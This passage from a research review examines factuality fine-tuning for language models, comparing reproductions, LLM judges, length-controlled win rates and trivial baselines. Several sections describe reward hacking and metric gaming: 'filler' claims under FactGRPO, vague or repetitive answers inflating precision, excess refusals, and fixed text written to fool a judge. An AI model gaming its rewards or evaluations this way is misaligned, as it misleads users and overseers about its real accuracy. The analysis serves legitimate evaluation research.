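| Factuality-aware supervised fine-tuning | 54.6 | 19.3% |
| FLAME (both stages factuality-aware) | 54.2 | 37.7% |

In the reproduction, FLAME scored 2.6 points above the standard pipeline on biographies. This is less than half the published gain of 5.6 points, but in the same direction. The win rate, however, was only 37.7%, compared with 51.2% in the original paper.

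Both forms of DPO greatly raised the win rate and slightly lowered factuality, though FActScore fell by only 0.4 points with the factuality-aware version, compared with 2.3 with the standard one. FLAME's win rate was already lower after supervised fine-tuning, at 19.3% compared with 26.1% for the standard version. The comparison isn't exact because the original reward models are not public and the original GPT-4 judge has been retired. Since both had to be replaced and there was only one training run, it is impossible to tell which change lowered the win rate.

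The released FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer than its base model and 6% more supported ones, while the total stayed near 46. When Amatya and colleagues used the method to train a smaller model, without the method's general-purpose training data, the combined score F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The average answer shrank from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. The total number of claims therefore rose slightly, so word count is a poor substitute for claim count.

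In the second part of the study, all five methods started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and were evaluated with VeriScore in the same way. The prompts were 490 biography requests and 248 fact-seeking instructions from a set called Alpaca-Fact. "Relevant precision" in the table is the score after a language model filters out irrelevant claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision, biographies | Relevant precision, biographies | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Relevant precision, Alpaca-Fact |
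|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

Only two long-form results were significantly better than the base model's, and both need qualification. One is FAITH's relevant precision on biographies. FAITH's supervised stage trains the model on the short reference answers of quiz-style datasets, and this cut its average biography from 274 words to 3. Answers this short make so few claims that their precision is weak evidence of how well the model would write a biography.

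The other is FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies after relevance filtering, which was 0.342 against the base model's 0.325. This gain is small and stops being significant when K changes from 20 to 23.

Long-form precision can also stay level while accuracy on short questions falls. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, FactGRPO's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, partly because it declined to answer many more questions. FAITH's accuracy fell to 17.0%. The published evaluation of FactGRPO covered only long answers, so it could not have shown such a loss.

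### Removing the irrelevant claims

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote long answers. On Alpaca-Fact, precision and the number of supported claims fall by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the filter stops counting irrelevant claims as supported but keeps them in the denominator. Removing them from both the numerator and the denominator would probably change precision less.

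The drops are also upper bounds, because the filter discarded many claims that did answer the question. In the human audit, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

Before filtering, the base model had the highest precision on biographies of any model that answered at length. After filtering, it fell behind FactGRPO, FLAME and, narrowly, FactAlign. The differences in precision between these four models are too small to be significant, but filtering would have changed their order on a leaderboard.

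Amatya and colleagues argue that the FactGRPO reward encourages "filler", meaning claims that are supported but irrelevant. In one of their examples, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 from the precision term and nothing from the judge. In another, the model was asked about a humorist called Shaolin and wrote about the Shaolin Temple, which earned 0.84. Saying only that it didn't know would have earned at most 0.1.

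These examples come from a first run that left out the judge's term by mistake. In a second run with the full reward, answers with more filler still earned higher rewards, and 36% of the biographies contained some. That doesn't show that the training produced the filler, because FactGRPO's rate was the lowest among the methods that wrote long answers, which ranged from 36% to 46%. Filtering also lowered its precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the base model. On Alpaca-Fact, however, FactGRPO lost more precision than the base model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The reward clearly allows filler, but the evidence that the model learned to exploit this in the second run is mixed.

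The study also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. On FLAME's reward, the base model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's model scored highest on its own reward, but only because the answers of all the other models failed that reward's format check. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence that an independent measure of factuality will rise.

### Why the two studies disagree

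The published precision gains for FactGRPO were 21 points on biographies and 19.5 on Alpaca-Fact. When Amatya and colleagues first reproduced it, they measured gains of 1.1 and 2.8 points, and supported claims fell on both sets, whereas the original paper reported a rise. The most obvious reason is that they trained far less. They ran 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and updated only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, while the original run updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a small gain because of the reduced training, and they describe the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve, not a test of the full method.

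The shorter reinforcement learning can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies, because they already disagree at the supervised stage, which comes first. Both studies used the same 3,000 training examples.

| | Original: base model | Original: after supervised stage | Reproduction: base model | Reproduction: after supervised stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, precision | 25.9% | 36.5% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
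| Biographies, supported claims | 10.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Alpaca-Fact, precision | 60.2% | 70.1% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Alpaca-Fact, supported claims | 30.7 | 22.9 | 19.8 | 17.1 |

The loss of detail reproduced on both sets, but the gain in precision did not reproduce on either. On biographies, the two studies' trained models scored about the same, but the base model scored differently. On Alpaca-Fact, the base models had similar precision and the trained ones differed. The two groups may have sampled answers or run the supervised stage differently. They also used different numbers of prompts and different language models inside VeriScore. The nine-point difference in the measured precision of the same base model is nearly half the published gain, so the absolute figures from one study can't serve as a baseline for the other.

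The studies agree more than they seem to about the judge's term. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from including it, but they compared precision, claim counts and short-answer accuracy. In the ablation by Chen and colleagues, adding the judge also made little difference to precision or detail. It did improve the GPT-4o win rate, which the common benchmark didn't include. The closest measure in the reproduction is how often the training judge preferred the trained model's answers, which was only about a third of the time.

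The reproduction ran each training method only once, so it can't show how much the results would vary between runs. A difference that fails its significance test may also still be real. The original study had no human check on its labels or its judge. On balance, the reproduction makes the published gains less certain without refuting them. Finding out how much of the 23-point average gain holds up would take a full-length run scored with both groups' evaluations.

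### Precision through vagueness

A model can also become more precise by making statements that are hard to get wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia and some from the models themselves. One of two filters then removed doubtful claims. The first kept claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true.

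The best combination was the model's own text filtered by the probe. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on biographies, the results were as follows, where "claims" counts all claims in the answers that the model did not decline to give:

| Training data | Precision | Claims per answer | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
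| Own text, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, probe filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Precision more than doubled after training, but the answers contained a sixth as many claims. Multiplying average precision by the average number of claims gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 after. Training on claims kept at random, whether or not they were true, accounted for about half of the gain in precision, probably because it also taught the model to write short answers and to decline more often. For the same model on medical terms, random selection accounted for only about a fifth of the gain.

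The probe worked better than the Wikipedia filter even though it let through more errors. Wikipedia supported only 86% of the claims in the probe-filtered biographies for Mistral. This may be partly due to the kind of claim the probe accepts. When the filters disagreed, the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter in every setting. For example, only the probe accepted the claims that the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer died and that he published books, while only the Wikipedia filter accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle.

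Claim counts can't detect this shift, since "published books" and "became a professor at Halle" each count as one supported claim. Two annotators therefore rated 100 of the trained model's biographies for detail, ignoring whether they were true, from 0 (nothing useful, or a refusal) to 2 (a solid answer with many details). The average was 0.95, or about 1.15 without the 17 refusals. One answer scored 0 even though its precision would be close to perfect. It read, in full: "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

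The paper argues that a vague answer is not always bad, since it can tell the reader something that a refusal would not. That seems right for a reader who knows nothing about the subject, but others can judge this only if the developer reports how vague the answers are, which none of the usual measures capture. The rise in detail level that Chen and colleagues report, for example, could come partly from sentences like the one about Bellevue's accessible location.

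This is also one of the few studies here that repeated its training, using three random seeds. Precision was quite stable across seeds, but the abstention rate sometimes was not. For Mistral on medical terms, the probe-filtered version had a precision of 68.8% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and an abstention rate of 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. A single run could have shown almost no refusals or many, with nearly the same precision.

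### Rewards for answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the share of supported claims with an all-or-nothing reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Unconfirmed claims therefore don't lower the reward, but a single contradicted claim reduces it to 0.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this all-or-nothing reward and, separately, with a reward based on VeriScore precision. The evaluation counted unsupported claims, so it didn't closely match the all-or-nothing reward, but the model trained with that reward still had the lower unsupported-claim rate in long answers, at 45.8% against 51.7%. The paper gives the untrained model's rate as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another, so the exact improvement is unclear, but it is at least ten points for either reward.

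The two rewards differed more in their effect on answer quality. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to general instructions, the score fell by 22.8% with the VeriScore reward and by only 1.4% with the all-or-nothing one. This agrees with the ablation by the other Chen group, where rewarding precision alone lowered the win rate. That group's reported precision gains also have some support here, since a different team obtained a substantial gain from a similar reward on a different model. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their model kept nearly the same number of correct claims and mainly dropped false ones.

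Some all-or-nothing rewards preserve detail less well. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 for answers that contained little information, but a model can still earn more reward by being brief if that makes an error-free answer sufficiently more likely. In one version, the evaluator checked only the final answer; in another, it also checked the model's summary of its reasoning.

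The study reports the share of answers without errors, the share of correct claims and the number of claims, from which one can calculate how many correct and incorrect claims an average answer contained. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with 100 questions in each set:

| | Answers without errors | Correct claims, share | Claims per answer | Correct per answer | Incorrect per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
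| **Biographies** | | | | | |
| Base model | 5.0% | 28.7% | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Trained, answer only | 44.0% | 52.2% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Trained, with summary | 44.2% | 75.7% | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| **LongFact** | | | | | |
| Base model | 38.0% | 89.9% | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Trained, answer only | 74.7% | 96.2% | 11.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Trained, with summary | 73.0% | 97.3% | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

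The two trained versions have nearly the same share of error-free answers on biographies, but the version with the summary makes more than twice as many correct claims per answer and fewer incorrect ones. The share of error-free answers also overstates how accurate both versions are, because the trained Qwen models refused roughly 30% of the biography questions and Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct.

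Whether the training was worthwhile depends on how accurate the model already was. On biographies, most of the base model's claims were wrong, and the answer-only version removed about nine incorrect claims for every two correct ones. On LongFact, which asks about broader topics, about 90% of the base model's claims were already correct, and the same training removed nearly ten correct claims and two incorrect ones per answer. The share of correct claims rose in both cases. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to make the answers longer again, and each had drawbacks.

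Other training methods also guard against such losses by adding terms to the reward, as Chen and colleagues did with the judge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality reward with a score from a model of human preferences, a format check and a length penalty to discourage padding. The reward of Wang and colleagues instead penalises answers that are too short.

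Training for coverage alone can do as much damage as training for precision alone. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, studied rewards based on rubrics, which list the points that a good answer should contain. A model trained to cover as many points as possible wrote more complete but longer answers, with more errors and unnecessary material. On a set of medical questions, these answers beat the base model's only 10.6% of the time.

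Ryu and colleagues then added a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be correct and necessary. Coverage stayed similar, the answers became shorter, and the win rate rose to 68.0%. On HealthBench, another set of health questions, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The precision term would give no credit for the facts about immigration law in the Leon Wildes answer, which are true but unnecessary.

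## Why do judges sometimes prefer the answer with more errors?

A judge without a search engine can rely only on the two answers and what it already knows, so it may not be able to tell an invented date from a real one. If the answer with more errors also covers more of the question, the judge will often choose it. This can be a mistake, but that answer may also be more useful despite its errors, and the win rate doesn't show which is the case.

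### How a pairwise judge reaches a verdict

Chen and colleagues took their judge's prompt from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 typical user instructions. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the version 2.0 prompt. The prompt gives the judge the instruction and two outputs, labelled only "m" and "M", and asks for the letter of the better one, based on "quality and relevance". It doesn't mention truth and supplies no evidence.

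A judge can tell from the text alone whether an answer addresses the question, how much it covers and how confident it sounds. It can spot a factual error only if the error contradicts the judge's knowledge or the rest of the answer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the base model's answer about Bellevue Hospital described the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. A large model probably has enough information about Quine to reject this. The same answer described a riot in the psychiatric ward on 10 August 1839 that killed 13 patients, which hardly any judge could confirm or refute from memory.

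*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the judge's average probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer over the other model's, expressed as a percentage. Swapping the two models turns a win rate of 60% into 40%. If the judge returns only a letter, a narrow preference counts as a full win, so a model that is slightly better on every prompt could score 100%.

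The order of the answers also affects the verdict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) showed judges the same pairs in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times for 78.7% of pairs on one dataset, and GPT-5.2 did so for 55.6% on another. AlpacaEval randomises the order, so neither model gains an advantage, but verdicts based on position still move the win rate towards 50%. If 78.7% of verdicts were based on position, a model that won every other pair would have a win rate of only about 61%.

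Repeating a comparison measures how stable the judge is, but a stable judge can still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped on 12 questions. The rate was 28% to 46% on the three coding questions, but 0%, 0% and 4% on the three knowledge questions. A judge that doesn't know a fact may make the same mistake every time. Its confidence may not reveal the mistake either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges on the relevance of search results and found that their confidence was almost the same for correct and incorrect verdicts.

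### Reasoning models that win with lower precision

Chen and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They compared QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six question sets, yet GPT-4o preferred their answers on all six. The table gives the averages and two of the sets, with the non-reasoning model's figure first:

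| | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-32B → QwQ-32B** | | | |
| Average of six sets | 51.4% → 38.3% | 21.9 → 27.3 | 68.0% |
| Biographies | 26.5% → 15.5% | 10.1 → 10.7 | 51.2% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.6% → 13.9% | 8.9 → 8.8 | 75.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1** | | | |
| Average of six sets | 55.0% → 44.7% | 30.7 → 27.0 | 55.0% |
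| Biographies | 39.8% → 31.8% | 24.0 → 19.0 | 60.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.3% → 14.8% | 10.9 → 8.0 | 54.1% |

Dividing supported claims by precision gives a rough estimate of the total number of claims. By this estimate, QwQ made about 5 more supported claims per answer than Qwen-2.5, but over 20 more unsupported ones. (The method tends to overestimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gives 29 unsupported claims per answer, while the published count is 22.)

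R1 is the stranger case because it won with fewer supported claims than V3. But its estimated total was slightly higher, at about 60 claims to V3's 56, so a judge that can't tell which claims have support would have found the two models' answers about equally detailed.

Apparent detail can't fully explain the preference. On both biographies and Factory-Hard, QwQ made well over 1.5 times as many claims as Qwen-2.5, but almost the same number of supported ones. Yet QwQ won half of the comparisons on biographies and three quarters on Factory-Hard. The study doesn't identify the cause of this difference.

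These results are weaker evidence of a preference for false statements than they appear, since VeriScore also rejects many claims that have support. If the correction from the audit by Amatya and colleagues applied equally to both models, the 13-point gap between QwQ and Qwen-2.5 would shrink to about 8 points. GPT-4o was also comparing how well the answers followed the instruction, so its verdicts don't measure factuality, and a win for the less precise answer doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed at its task.

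### What judges catch when errors are planted

Planting known errors tests a judge more directly. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into the records of AI agents that carried out clinical tasks and varied how much of each record the judges saw. Its discrimination score is 0 when a judge can't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

Judges who saw only the final answer scored −0.01 on errors that left that answer unchanged. They could hardly have done better, since the answer contained no trace of the error, but they still flagged 56% of the correct runs. Misreported clinical values are closer to the problem of checking facts. The score on these errors rose by 0.64 when judges saw the data that the agent had retrieved from the patient's record, because they could compare the reported value with the real one. With the full record of the run, the overall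 score reached 0.75.

Changing the judges' instructions while keeping the evidence the same moved the score by at most 0.10, so telling a judge to be careful about facts probably helps much less than giving it the facts. Showing the agent's reasoning didn't improve overall discrimination and reduced detection of misreported values by 0.18, which is a reason to hide a reasoning model's chain of thought from the judge.

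In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models played court judges and were given case materials with a planted error by counsel, along with the correct record. They adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). This shows that models can often avoid an error when the right information is available, although they may have remembered the case instead of checking the record. But they rarely pointed the error out, with a correction rate of 9%, or 25% when the prompt stated their obligations. A model that compares two answers has to penalise errors, so avoiding them in its own writing isn't enough.

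Judges may also miss false statements when they have no reference to check them against. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to write text from factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of the same data. The judges scored each text for faithfulness to its data, so they were right to give high scores to false statements that matched the data. But when asked directly, they couldn't reliably tell which kind of text they were reading.

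Judges' mistakes about correctness tend to be too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on problems with known answers, roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Incomplete evidence can instead make judges too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges who compared 624 answers with reference answers were too lenient 5 times and too strict 66 times, mostly where the references were incomplete. Supplying evidence therefore helps a judge only if it covers the true details as well as the false ones. Even then, the judge may misuse it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) refers to earlier work in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify.

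### Human judges and InstructGPT

People who compare answers often can't check obscure facts, and their preferences have shaped language models since the first instruction-tuned systems. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that human labellers preferred. They called the result InstructGPT.

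Preference and accuracy both improved from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time, and the hallucination rate fell from 41% to 21%. The hallucination rates cover only "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. Labellers could find these errors by rereading the input, which they can't do for a question about an obscure person.

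Commentators also cite the paper for the opposite finding, that reinforcement learning increased hallucination compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. They base this on its chart of closed-domain errors, and note that labellers still preferred the final model to the supervised one 73.4% of the time. Their reading of the chart may well be right, but the text gives no hallucination rate for the supervised model, and its figures of 41% and 21% apply only to the comparison with GPT-3. The chart also pools three model sizes, while the win rate is measured against the largest supervised model, so the two results don't cover the same set of answers.

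The study also suggests that the effect of confidence depends on what labellers are told to value. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had instructed labellers to reward "epistemic humility", though they didn't test this by varying confidence while keeping the content fixed. Still, labellers can prefer an unhelpfully cautious answer as well as an overconfident one.

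### Length-controlled win rates

Length is the bias that researchers have worked hardest to correct. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer AlpacaEval's instructions as concisely as possible, normally, and with as much detail as possible. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo with its normal answers. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo itself and for an older GPT-4:

| Model and measure | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
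|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, raw win rate | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, but the length-controlled rate by only about 10.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues first fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model $m$, a comparison model $b$ and an instruction $x$, the probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

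$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\text{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ captures the judge's general preference for one model over the other. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so that each additional increase in length matters less. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length term to zero, calculates $q$ for each instruction and takes the average.

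Suppose a fine-tuned model and its base model answer 200 equally difficult prompts. On 100 prompts, their answers are equally long and the fine-tuned model wins 45 times. On the other 100, the fine-tuned model's answers are 200 words longer and it wins 65 times. Its raw win rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%.

The equal-length prompts give $\theta_m - \theta_b = \ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$. The standard deviation of the length difference is 100 words, so the longer answers have a length feature of $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. To match the 65% win rate on the prompts with longer answers, $\phi$ has to be about 0.85. Setting the length term to zero for all 200 prompts gives a predicted win rate of $\text{logistic}(-0.20)$, or 45%. The fine-tuned model appeared to win only because many of its answers were longer.

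The calculation can't show why the judge liked the longer answers. The 45% figure is fairer if the additional 200 words were padding, but if they contained something the user needed, the correction has removed a real advantage. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

The correction also doesn't account for errors that leave the length unchanged. Suppose the fine-tuned model replaces "in the early eighteenth century" with an exact but false date, and the judge prefers the exact date. The additional wins raise $\theta_m$, which the correction doesn't adjust. Wins due to lists, an assured tone, or a judge's preference for its own style have the same effect. The method also measures length rather than the number of claims, so it wouldn't detect answers that become denser in claims as they get shorter, as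 they did in the reproduction of FactAlign.

The estimate is also unreliable when the two models' answers never have similar lengths. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. FAITH, with its three-word biographies, is an extreme example. There are no comparisons between its answers and the base model's at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate the judge's preference.

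Someone can exploit this weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for answers that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty that keeps $\phi$ small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. The judge can also fail in more basic ways. Zheng and colleagues won comparisons with constant text that ignored the instruction.

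Length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$). This doesn't show that the corrected win rate is better at detecting errors, because voters may also focus on surface features instead of facts, as Dubois and colleagues note.

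### When the judge may be right

A judge can reject a precise answer without being biased. The answer about Leon Wildes that turned into an essay on immigration law deserved to lose, despite its many correct facts. A biography that says only that its subject "was born and is known for his work" might also deserve to lose, even to one with a few wrong dates.

Whether an answer with more errors is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. In the invented example from the first section, the base model's answer had 12 supported, 5 unconfirmed and 3 false claims, and the fine-tuned model's answer had 6 supported and 2 false ones. Let a true claim be worth 1 to the reader and a false one cost $c$. If the unconfirmed claims are worth nothing either way, the base model's answer is better when

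$$12 - 3c > 6 - 2c, \qquad \text{so when} \qquad c < 6.$$

A reader with a casual question could reasonably prefer the longer answer, while a doctor looking up a dose might think that one false statement outweighs far more than six true ones. The threshold of six also depends on the five unconfirmed claims. It rises to 11 if they are all true and falls to 1 if they are all false.

The same reasoning applies to QwQ, which made about 5 more supported claims per answer than Qwen-2.5 and over 20 more unsupported ones. The additional information justifies GPT-4o's preference for QwQ only if an unsupported claim harms the reader less than about a quarter as much as a supported one helps. That could be true if many of the unsupported claims are correct. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 and more unsupported ones, so information can justify its wins only if enough of its unsupported claims are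 correct. Its answers may still have been more relevant or better organised.

### Telling bias from a preference for information

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A judge is biased if something irrelevant to the task changes its verdict while the quality of the answers stays the same. It makes a judgement error if it misses a real difference in quality, such as a factual mistake, because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability. Judges that prefer answers with more errors could be biased or making judgement errors, or they could be rewarding useful information.

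One can separate these explanations by changing one thing in an answer and asking the judge to compare the two versions, in both orders:

| Change to the answer | Verdict to expect from a good judge | What a different verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Say the same things in more words | No preference for the longer version | Length bias |
| Use a more assured tone without changing any claim | No preference for the assured version | Bias towards confidence |
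| Add true claims that help to answer the question | Prefers the fuller version | The judge undervalues information |
| Replace a true detail with a false one of similar length and precision | Prefers the original | The judge missed the error |

If the judge fails the last test, repeating the test with evidence for the correct detail shows whether the judge only lacked the information. The clinical study suggests that evidence will often help. People should judge at least some of the same pairs, because they may share the model's biases.

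These tests describe the judge in general. To find out why a particular model won, a developer can delete the false claims from both models' answers and run the comparison again. If the model still wins, its false claims weren't the reason. If it no longer wins, they probably were, but deleting them also shortens the answers. Deleting the same number of true claims from another copy of each answer shows how much of the change is due to length.

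QwQ's result on Factory-Hard would be a good test case. Removing every unsupported claim would leave both models with about nine claims per answer. If the win rate stayed near 76%, it would have to come mostly from relevance or presentation.

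## Which trivial systems score well, and on which measures?

Scoring a useless system can test a whole metric, not just a judge. If a program that replies "no comment" to every question gets a top score, the metric leaves out something that users need. Such trivial baselines need little or no training, and their scores often follow directly from the metric's formula.

Giving every useless system a low score doesn't show that a metric ranks useful models correctly. A metric that rates a useless system highly may still rank real models correctly, as long as none of them behaves like that system. Fine-tuning makes this hard to rely on, because training towards a metric can produce whatever behaviour raises the score. For example, FAITH's three-word biographies come close to the baseline that gives a single safe fact.

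### Seven useless systems

The table shows how seven trivial baselines score on the basic measures. The scores hold if the verifier makes no mistakes and counts a repeated claim every time, and if the article and the source document are accurate. The first row shows the base model from the invented example in the first section, for comparison. Win rates can't be calculated from a formula, so those for the first six baselines are what one would expect from a good judge comparing them with this base model.

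| System | Factual precision | Factual error rate | Detail level | Abstention rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (20 claims) | 60% | 15% | 12 | 0% | – |
| Always refuses | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0 | 100% | near 0% |
| Gives one safe fact | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0% | near 0% |
| Repeats that fact 20 times | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0% | near 0% |
| States 20 obvious truths | 100% | 0% | 20 | 0% | low |
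| Recites the same article of 100 claims for every question | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% | near 0% |
| Copies a source document of 50 claims | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0% | depends on the task |
| Sends a fixed text written to win over the judge | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0 | 0% | high if the judge falls for it |

Five of these systems make claims, and all five have perfect precision and zero unsupported-claim rate, errors per answer and share of answers with any error. Four of them also beat the base model on detail level. Of the measures in the table, only the win rate can show that the base model is better than those four.

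The score of a system that makes few claims depends on how the metric treats answers without claims. FActScore leaves out declined questions, so a system that refuses 999 questions and answers one with a safe fact has a precision of 100%. If answers without claims counted as zero, its precision would be 0.1%.

### Refusals and safe facts

*TruthfulQA* (2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always says "No comment" is therefore perfectly truthful, even on questions it could have answered correctly. For this reason, the benchmark also scores whether answers are informative. With a truthfulness score alone, FactGRPO's additional refusals on this benchmark would have counted in its favour.

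Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA outdated because its questions have ended up in training data and some of its reference answers are wrong. Their own benchmark, HalluLens, still needs a similar pairing of measures, because a model that always refuses would get a perfect score on one of its tasks. That task asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal whose name combines parts of real animals' names, so the right response is to decline. Another task asks short questions based on Wikipedia articles and counts a refusal as a failure, because the answers were probably in the models' training data.

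Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Chen et al. and Amatya et al. both fine-tuned, declined to answer 83.1% of these Wikipedia questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 48.4% of the time, by far the lowest rate among the small models (Mistral-7B was wrong 81.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 85.2%). But it answered only 8.7% of all the questions correctly, the lowest share of the 13 models tested.

Brief answers can also score well on precision. On HalluLens questions that call for at least a paragraph, Claude-3-haiku had the second-highest precision of the 13 models and the second-lowest recall. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. Bang and colleagues include it because a model could otherwise improve its score by writing less. A system that gives one safe fact would have a recall of about 3%, but a system that repeats that fact 32 times would have perfect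 recall if the verifier counts every repetition.

### Repetition and obvious facts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by repeating ten times that he is a human. To find out whether a model can learn such tricks, they wrote two sorts of useless biography for five people. One sort stated obvious facts, and the other repeated easy facts and listed several alternatives where the truth was uncertain. They then used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate many more examples in both styles, and fine-tuned Mistral and the much older and smaller GPT-2 on them.

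They gave the trained models an ordinary request for a biography and scored the answers with FActScore and SAFE. They also used both metrics with CORE, a filter that removes repetitive and uninformative claims before verification:

| Model | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary answers | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trained on obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
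| Mistral, trained on repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trained on obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, trained on repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

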